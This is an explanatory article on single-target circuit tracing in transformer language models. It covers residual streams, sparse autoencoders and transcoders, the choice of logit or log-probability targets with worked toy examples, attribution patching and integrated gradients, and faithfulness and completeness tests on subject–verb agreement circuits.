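# Tracing sparse feature circuits from a single target token in transformer language models

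## What it means to explain one predicted token

Circuit tracing is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token through a long chain of arithmetic that nobody designed by hand. In single-target circuit tracing, a researcher picks one prompt and one output token, the target token, and works backwards from the model's score for that token to the internal parts that produced it. The result is a small graph, called a circuit, that connects the words of the prompt to the prediction.

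In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can hardly have memorised its acronym; it had to get the letters from the words in the name. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats "DAG" as one token, so the whole answer is a single prediction, and one can try to find out where it came from.

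### From a prompt to a score for every token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, a learned list of numbers. It then keeps one running vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the 32-layer model used in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but lets layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a component in the second layer can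 directly feed one in the twentieth.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. (GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.) Each head determines separately which positions to read from and what to copy from them. To choose the positions, it compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from that position and each earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. To copy, it takes a transformed version of the vector at each of those positions, scales it by the weight, and adds the total to the current position's stream. With the weights held fixed, the copying is linear.

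The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these neurons as pattern detectors. Each neuron measures how well the stream matches its input pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by that function's output. The nonlinearity makes MLP layers hard to decompose. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of their work.

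After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities from which the model samples its next token. The model appends this token to the text and repeats the computation. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt. The model therefore predicts the next token at that position, which is called the target position.

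All this adding has a useful consequence. The final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit of any token splits into a sum as well:

logit = contribution of the last position's own embedding + contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all MLP layers

We can easily calculate how much each component directly raised or lowered the target token's logit if we treat the scaling factor of the normalization step just before the unembedding as a constant for a given prompt. But a component can also matter a great deal without directly affecting the logit, by changing what later components do. Explaining a token therefore means finding the components that directly affected its logit, then the components that affected those, and so on back to the prompt.

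### Why neurons make poor units

Neurons are the obvious units to trace, and some in vision models work well, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one orientation, and uses the weights to show how the network builds them from simpler line detectors. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that one connection is effectively 25 connections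 that can't be considered individually.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of neurons, that represents some property of the input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that these features cannot each have their own neuron. They can still have nearly perpendicular directions, because although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

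Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, since one active feature also looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but the interference stays low because rare features seldom occur together.

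Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features instead, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7, even though there is no superposition. Partly for this reason, they gave up on training models whose neurons would each respond to a single feature from the start.

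They instead left the model unchanged and learned a better set of units afterwards. A dictionary here is a second, much wider network that describes an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs the activation it receives as input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 features, and the typical feature was far easier to interpret than a neuron.

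A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders because an SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes the feature's influence hard to trace through an MLP layer. The tokens with the strongest direct effect on one feature of a GPT-2 small transcoder include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to detect surnames, mostly Polish ones.

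SAE features depend partly on the training run, so they are not fixed properties of the model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on identical data learn substantially different features if they start from different random seeds. Some researchers also still use neurons to describe circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) states the counterclaim in its title, and *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline that automatically traces and describes circuits, uses MLP neurons as its units.

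### Circuits, from attention heads to features

A model can be drawn as a graph, with its parts as nodes and an edge wherever one part feeds another. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the word this way in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and their example became a standard one. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over many sentences of this kind, the right name's logit averages 3.56 higher than the wrong one's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

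Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back by hand. They first found attention heads at the last position that copy a name into the output. Further back, they found heads that steer the copying away from the repeated name, and then heads that detect the repetition. The circuit has 26 heads, including some unexpected backup heads that take over the copying only when the researchers disable the usual ones. The structure one finds therefore depends partly on what one has disabled. The circuit did better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest of the researchers' tests.

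Finding circuits by hand was slow. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the routine these studies shared. Researchers choose a behaviour, with a dataset and a metric for it, decide which units of the model to study, and then remove connections until only the necessary ones remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It works from output to input, replaces each connection's value with the value from a prompt that lacks the behaviour, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to later years, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

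A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP layers is hard to interpret because each component does many unrelated things. Finding one circuit for a whole dataset also assumes that the model uses the same mechanism for every prompt in it, an assumption that *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) calls into question.

Features offered a way around the first problem. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAE features as nodes and estimated each one's effect on the output with gradients. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because some of the nodes are error terms, which lump together everything the SAEs failed to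 reconstruct. Also in 2024, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* expressed the residual stream as a sum of SAE features and errors to connect earlier features to later ones, and Dunefsky and colleagues built circuits from transcoder features.

The finer resolution produced so many nodes that intervening on them directly became impractical, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). Ameisen and colleagues responded in 2025 with attribution graphs, which record how much each feature directly adds to later features and to the logits on one prompt. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes this as an attempt to reunite research on circuits with research on features, which had become separate. Later in 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released *circuit-tracer*, an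 open-source library for making such graphs in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It needs only one prompt, whereas earlier tools needed a dataset and a metric. Using one prompt avoids averaging over prompts that the model may process differently, but the resulting circuit initially explains the model's behavior only on that prompt.

### The method in outline

In the acronym case, the researchers fix the prompt and take "DAG" as the target token. They trace backwards from its logit to the features that added to it, then to the features that added to those, until they reach the prompt tokens. Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges, so they prune it to the parts that most influence the target. They label the remaining features, largely by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly, and group features that play the same role.

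The graph becomes readable only after that. Three paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", one from each word. Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position in the acronym, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole, and ends at the "DAG" logit. Features that are active in acronyms generally also add to this logit.

The last step is to test the graph on the original model. Researchers trace the graph in a stand-in model that has dictionary features in place of the MLP layers, and this model could compute the same output in a different way from the original. So they increase or decrease some of the features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

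Hanna and colleagues call feature circuits highly general, provided the behaviour is "expressible as a single next-token prediction". Choosing a plural verb after "The keys on the cabinet" qualifies, and so does naming the sport that Michael Jordan plays. A refusal or a long argument is harder to express this way because it spans many tokens, each produced by a separate run of the model with its own logits. The researcher must either find one token that determines the behaviour or use a method like that of *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026), which groups many sampled continuations and needs no hand-picked target.

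## Choosing the number to trace back from

A trace has to start from a single number, computed at the target position. It then scores each feature by how much the feature moved that number. The usual score is the feature's activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the number changes with the activation. Which features count as causes therefore depends on the number chosen, because a feature that didn't move it drops out of the circuit even if it changed the model's output in some other way.

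The target token's logit means little on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to every logit would leave the output unchanged, because softmax responds only to differences between logits. The common alternatives to tracing back from the target token's logit alone each subtract a different quantity from it.

### Four targets

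Here ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, p(v) is its probability, t is the target token, and N is the vocabulary size.

- Raw logit: ℓ(t)
- Demeaned logit: ℓ(t) − (1/N) Σ ℓ(v), summing over the whole vocabulary
- Logit difference: ℓ(t) − ℓ(f), where f is one other token that the researcher chooses
- Log-probability: log p(t) = ℓ(t) − log Σ exp ℓ(v)

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, for example, uses the demeaned logit. The logit difference between two tokens equals the log-odds between them because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes.

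The log-probability is the only one of the four that isn't linear in the logits. Its gradient is

∇ log p(t) = ∇ℓ(t) − Σ p(v) ∇ℓ(v)

So for small changes it behaves like the demeaned logit, except that each token is weighted by its probability in the average. A token that the model would almost never produce has little effect on that average.

### A worked example

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Their graph has two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits for "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and runs through basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower it for "football".

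A toy version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "basketball", "football" and "piano", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities are then about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Three features contributed to these logits:

- Feature A added 2 to all three.
- Feature B, a general sport feature, added 2 to "basketball" and 2 to "football".
- Feature C, a Jordan feature, added 1 to "basketball" and took 1 from "football".

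For small changes, each target amounts to a set of weights on the three logits. To get a feature's credit, we multiply its contribution to each logit by that logit's weight and add up the results.

| Target | Weights (basketball, football, piano) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Demeaned logit | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Difference from "football" | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
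| Log-probability (first-order) | 0.133, −0.117, −0.016 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With the raw logit as the target, A ties for first place even though it changed no probabilities. This is the right target for finding everything that raised the token's score, but some of those things will have made no difference to the prediction.

The demeaned logit measures how far "basketball" is above the average token, so A gets no credit. B also loses most of its credit, but only because the example's vocabulary is tiny. If B added 2 to the logit of each of 100 sports in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average logit would rise by only 0.002, and B would keep nearly all its credit. In a real model, demeaning therefore removes uniform shifts but barely reduces the credit given to features that promote a whole category of answers.

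Taking the difference from "football" leaves only C. This is the target for someone who wants to know why the model chose basketball over football. It doesn't show why the model named a sport, since B cancels completely.

The log-probability suits the more open question of why "basketball" rather than anything else the model might plausibly have produced. Its gradient equals 1 − p(t) times the difference between the target's logit gradient and a weighted average of its competitors' logit gradients. "Football" has 88% of the probability not assigned to "basketball", so the comparison is mostly with "football", and C again ranks far above B.

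The factor 1 − p(t) also explains why the log-probability credits are so small. The model is 87% confident, so the factor is only 0.13, and it approaches zero as confidence rises. It scales every feature's credit equally, so the ranking on a given prompt stays the same, but comparing credits between a confident prediction and an uncertain one would be misleading. The credits are also only estimates. Removing C would lower the log-probability by 0.57, more than twice the 0.25 in the table, because the log-probability falls faster as the model becomes less sure. For the other three targets, the estimates are exact in this toy case because those targets are linear in the logits.

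Some experimental evidence shows the same pattern in image classifiers, which also turn logits into probabilities with softmax. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) slightly changed image pixels along four different gradients in each of nine networks. Following the gradient of the raw logit, or of the logit minus the other classes' average, raised the target class's logit. Following the gradient of the difference from the runner-up, or of a probability-weighted contrast like the one above, raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy. They found that subtracting the average barely changed the explanations, which fits the arithmetic about large vocabularies.

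### Asking why one token and not another

Yin and Neubig (2022) brought contrastive targets to language models. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, they argued that a single prediction mixes many decisions. To continue "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", a model has to choose a verb, put it in the "-ing" form and pick something dogs do. They scored the words of the prompt, not internal features, but the choice of target works the same way. When they asked only why GPT-2 predicted "barking", the highest score went to "from", which mainly determines the grammar. When they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" stood out, and when the alternative was "walking", the word "stop" did.

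To test this more systematically, they used sentence pairs in which a known word determines the grammatical choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. In both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores identified the known word better overall than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. For most scoring methods, the advantage grew with the distance between that word and the prediction. This is decent evidence that contrast helps when the researcher already knows the relevant alternative. Grammar is a favourable case, though, because the alternative is obvious. In the "barking" example, the explanation changed considerably with the choice of alternative.

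*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines a word's contribution to a logit difference as its contribution to one logit minus its contribution to the other. One can therefore trace the difference by attributing to both tokens, using the same method for each, and subtracting the results.

### How much the choice changes the result

The most direct evidence on which number to choose comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how the output changes. They also have to choose a number to measure that change, and some have compared the options.

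Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared metrics in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. When the second prompt named a different subject, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large if they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as large if they measured the logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so which position seemed to matter more depended on the metric.

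Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the correct name's logit in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In one of Zhang and Nanda's set-ups, the altered prompt cut the correct name's probability to 0.03. Patching in a harmful head could then lower it by at most 0.03, barely enough to stand out from the other heads, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both. The logit difference still revealed both heads because it can fall below zero.

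Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend computing several metrics, and where these disagree they trust the logit difference most, which is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. It is mostly linear in what each component adds, and it doesn't change when a component raises both logits equally. But it can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. A patch that damages the model pushes its predictions towards uniform, which looks like an improvement if the model had favoured the wrong answer. They suggest checking the two logits separately.

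Conmy and colleagues got better results with KL divergence than with the logit difference when they searched for whole circuits. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A circuit's logit difference can be larger than the full model's, so a search that maximises it can score well by removing components that work against the right answer, even though they are part of what the model does. KL divergence is never negative, and it rises above zero whenever the circuit's output distribution differs from the model's. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

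These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the logit difference helps locate the parts that favour one answer over another, while KL divergence helps check whether a circuit reproduces the model. The exact ratios come from patching large components in old models and probably don't carry over to feature graphs. But probability can't fall below zero, and the logit difference cancels any boost shared by both answers. Both facts follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any unit.

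### Several tokens, one position

By default, Hanna and colleagues' library *circuit-tracer* traces back from each of the ten most likely next tokens, or from each of the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, whichever set is smaller. In the toy example, "basketball" has 87% of the probability and "football" brings the total to 98%, so the graph would end in two logits. The library prunes the graph with Ameisen and colleagues' procedure, which weights each logit by its probability, so it tends to remove features that matter only for unlikely answers. Users can change the number of tokens or supply another function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them.

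*ADAG* instead traces from the sum of the top logits, five by default. This is convenient, but it can miss features that raise one top logit and lower another. If we trace from the sum of the "basketball" and "football" logits, A and B each get 4 and C gets 0, because C raised one logit as much as it lowered the other. C would fall below any threshold, even though it was the only feature that helped to decide between the two sports. *ADAG* does record each circuit neuron's contribution to each logit, but a neuron like C might not be in the circuit.

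The output tokens in a graph are all alternatives for the same position, so a graph with ten output tokens covers ten possible next tokens. Explaining what the model writes after that requires further traces at later positions.

### Answers longer than one token

The tokenizer determines how much of an answer a single target can contain. For "DAG", the target token is the lower-case "dag", because Ameisen and colleagues' tokenizer marks capitals with a special "Caps Lock" token, which is already in the prompt before the "N". The graph therefore shows where the letters came from, but not why they are capitalized, since that was settled earlier.

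Where the prompt stops also matters. Ameisen and colleagues' list of test prompts includes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", with "SG" as the target. The documentation for Hanna and colleagues' library has the same prompt with one more letter, "(IAS", which leaves only "G" to predict. A trace from "G" has to account for only one word of the name, "Group", rather than both "Security" and "Group".

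Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing answers that are a single token, such as the names in the sentences about Mary and John. When an answer spans several tokens, they usually have to trace from the first one. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Costa Rica is" with "San José", which the tokenizer splits into "San" and "José". A trace from "San" would credit features that promote San Salvador as readily as those that promote San José. Contrasting the two cities is impossible at this position because both begin with "San". One would have to add "San" to the prompt and contrast "José" with "Salvador" at the next position, but that trace wouldn't explain why the model predicted "San".

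The log-probability of the full answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p("San José") = log p("San") + log p("José", given "San")

The first term can be close to zero, meaning the model is nearly certain of that token, while the second is very low. A circuit for the first token may therefore explain only the easy part of the answer. An answer can also have several possible first tokens. If a model might write either "basketball" or "Basketball", raising the logit of the capitalised version lowers the log-probability of the lowercase one, so a log-probability target understates the effect of a feature that promotes both.

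In longer outputs, it can be hard to find any suitable token. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, where they tried to explain the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They targeted the first token at which the output left a correct path and contrasted it with a token that would have kept the output on that path. Four language models proposed where the output went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to lead to a correct answer. They also required a logit difference above 1, which means the model gave the wrong token more than 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

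They found clean pairs of tokens for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics, but only about 20% in coding and in following instructions, and 17% in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Looser criteria would have included more cases, but most of these failures had no clear pair from which to start a trace.

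## Estimating each feature's effect with patching and gradients

After choosing the number to trace back from, a researcher needs to find out how much each feature affected it. One way is to change a feature, rerun the rest of the model and see how the number changes. But this takes a separate run for each feature, and even a small model with dictionaries attached has hundreds of thousands of features. Marks and colleagues instead use gradients to estimate all these effects at once. The estimates are good for most features but poor for some in the early layers, and several later papers try to improve them.

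### Features and errors as parts of the model

An ordinary language model computes with activation vectors, not SAE features, so the first step is to rewrite the activations. An SAE splits an activation x into

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active (zero for most features on any given input), and b is a constant vector. The error term ε is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the two sides are equal by definition, and swapping one for the other leaves the model's output unchanged. The swap makes the feature activations and errors variables in the computation, so researchers can set them to other values or take gradients with respect to them.

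Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M: one for the embeddings, and three for each of the six layers, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each feature at each token position is a node in the graph, and so is each error term. The errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, according to an early version of their paper, so leaving them out would discard information that the model uses. Unlike a feature, an error node is a whole vector with no readable meaning.

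### The indirect effect

The method usually starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. Take "The teacher" as the clean prompt and "The teachers" as the patch prompt, and let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when we give a the value it has on the patch prompt, keep the clean prompt, and let the rest of the model run on:

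IE(a) = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt)

Suppose m is −3 on "The teacher", and setting one plural-noun feature to its value on "The teachers" raises m to −1. That feature's indirect effect is then 2. The term comes from causal analysis, where it means the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change from singular to plural, and the intermediate variable is the feature.

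Activation patching applied to a single feature gives that feature's exact effect, but every node needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron nodes for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a first-order Taylor approximation instead. It treats m as a straight line in a, with the slope that m has at the clean value:

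IE(a) ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a, at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes supply the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every node. Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than separately patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to the edges between components and found that it beat all the existing automated methods. Nanda recommended the approximation mainly for generating hypotheses to check with real interventions. For that purpose, missing an important node is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because researchers check only the flagged nodes and so can correct only the second error.

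### Where the straight line goes wrong

The gradient estimate can miss a node that affects m. Suppose m rises one for one with a feature's activation until the activation reaches 3, and is flat from there on. The activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the patch prompt. Patching the feature lowers m from 3 to 0, so its indirect effect is −3. But m is flat where the activation is 4, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, and any positive threshold would exclude the feature.

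Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this kind in attention. When a head already puts nearly all its attention weight on one position, a tiny change to a query or key hardly alters the weights, but a large change may move nearly all the weight to another position. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

They also found misses caused by cancellation, where a node raises the number directly but lowers it through later layers. If the two effects are +10 and −9, the true total is 1. If the approximation overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. In one miss they examined, the direct effect was 12 times the total effect. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires one extra backward pass per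 layer.

Marks and colleagues compared the first-order estimates for SAE features with exact effects on 30 inputs. Most were accurate, but those for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream were too low. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) relays Nanda's explanations for similar failures with larger components. Patching the residual stream is a big change, and normalization, which rescales the whole vector, responds nonlinearly to big changes. The first MLP layer in GPT-2 small acts as a kind of extended embedding, so patching it is much like swapping one word for another.

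A single feature can run into the same problem, even though it is normally a small part of an activation. In the SAE that Marks and colleagues trained for the first MLP layer, only 5 features are active at a time on average, compared with 69 to 160 in the later MLP layers, so each probably carries a large share of the layer's output. A change that early also has to pass through every later nonlinearity.

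To get better estimates, Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method measures the slope at several points between the patched value and the clean one, and averages them:

IE(a) ≈ (1/N) × Σ (gradient of m at αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The sum runs over α = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to (N − 1)/N, and they used N = 10. In the toy example, the ten points are activations of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The slope is 1 at eight of them and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is −3.2, close to the true −3. The estimates for the early layers improved a lot. The method needs ten gradient computations instead of one, and nodes that feed into each other need separate computations, so the number of computations also grows with the model's depth.

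### From scores to a circuit

Marks and colleagues average each node's estimated effect over the dataset and keep the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold. They then score the edges in a similar way. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d,

weight(u → d) ≈ (gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

From right to left, this is how much u changes, how much d changes as a direct result, and how much that matters for m. When computing the middle factor, they treat all the nodes between u and d as constants, so that influence passing through a third node doesn't count towards this edge. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later tested a similar choice on circuits made of neurons, and edges that counted only direct influence gave more faithful circuits than edges that included the indirect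 routes. The weights are still estimates, because a feature's influence on a later one can pass through nonlinear steps. (Transcoders make the edges exact, provided the attention patterns stay fixed.)

When all the prompts follow one template, so that the subject is always the second word, for example, Marks and colleagues average each feature's effect over prompts separately at each position. Otherwise, they add up a feature's effects across positions before averaging over prompts, so the circuit no longer shows where in the text the feature had its effect.

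Averaging can also hide a feature's effect. A feature that raises m by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero, so it is left out of the circuit even though it changed m on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which keeps such a feature but loses the sign of its effect.

### Using a single prompt

Many prompts have no natural partner. For these, Marks and colleagues compare the model with a version of itself in which the feature is off, by putting zero in place of a_patch:

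IE(a) = m(prompt, with a set to 0) − m(prompt)

The first-order estimate is then minus the activation times the gradient. The usual score for tracing a single prompt omits the minus sign, which appears here because the formula measures the effect of removing the feature. A feature that is inactive on the prompt scores exactly zero, whereas with a pair of prompts it can have a nonzero score if it is active on the other one.

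The two versions also identify different features. Comparing a pair of prompts cancels whatever they have in common. Both "The teacher" and "The teachers" need a verb, so a feature that prepares for a verb in general will have about the same value on both, and its estimated effect will be close to zero. Nanda notes that a pair of Mary and John sentences that differ only in who gives the bag to whom can't show how the model recognises the type of sentence. Setting features to zero can show this if the target number also depends on that recognition. On single prompts, Marks and colleagues used minus the log-probability of the correct next token, which depends on everything that makes the token likely. The resulting circuit covers more of the computation but is less specific to any one decision.

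### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues tested the method on a grammatical task in which the model reads the beginning of a sentence and chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and they cover four sentence structures.

| Structure | Example prompt | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
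| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do, does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

The last two are harder because another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In "The athlete that the managers like", the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is nearer.

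To see how much of the behaviour a circuit C accounts for, they kept the circuit's nodes as they were and set every other node to its average value at that position over the dataset. They then computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the average of m for the full model and m(∅) is the average when every node has its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model that has general information about the task but none about the particular sentence.

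The test used pairs that hadn't been used to find the circuit, but it left out the first third of the circuit because early nodes mostly respond to specific words, and the new sentences contained different ones. This is a sensible reason, but it means the scores are no evidence that the early part of a circuit is right.

The earlier comparison of about 100 feature nodes with 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M comes from this test, averaged over the four structures. In the much larger Gemma-2-2B, 500 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 50,000 neurons accounted for only half. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance moderately, but removing those for the residual stream reduced it severely and limited how well a circuit of any size could do. Part of the performance that the small circuits reproduce therefore depends on error vectors that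 nobody can interpret.

The error nodes also make faithfulness a less reliable measure of progress. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse SAE leaves more information in its error term, which counts as a single node. Worse SAEs can therefore produce circuits that look smaller and more faithful.

The second test, completeness, reverses the first. It sets the circuit's own nodes to their averages and keeps everything else:

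completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal score is 0, because removing a circuit that contains everything relevant should leave none of the model's performance on the task. Disabling a few feature nodes eliminated that performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. So a few features are necessary for the behaviour, but reproducing it takes many more, which is unsurprising because disrupting one step can stop a long computation.

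They also asked people to rate each node's interpretability from 0 to 100. For agreement across a relative clause, the 30 most important features averaged 62 and the 30 most important neurons averaged 30. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

### A readable circuit with a score of 0.21

Even 100 nodes are a lot to label by hand, so for agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate, while keeping its faithfulness above 0.2. The resulting circuit in Pythia-70M had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

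The circuit has two pathways. For "The girl that the teacher sees", features in the first pathway detect that "girl" is singular, and later features promote singular verbs in general. The second pathway starts the same way, but further features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model uses it to predict the main verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to process the two structures in nearly the same way.

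Suppose the full model favours the right verb by a log-odds of 3, or about 20 to 1, and has no preference when all nodes are set to their averages. With a score of 0.21, the circuit on its own would have a log-odds of 0.63, or just under 2 to 1, so it would still favour the right verb, but much less strongly than the full model.

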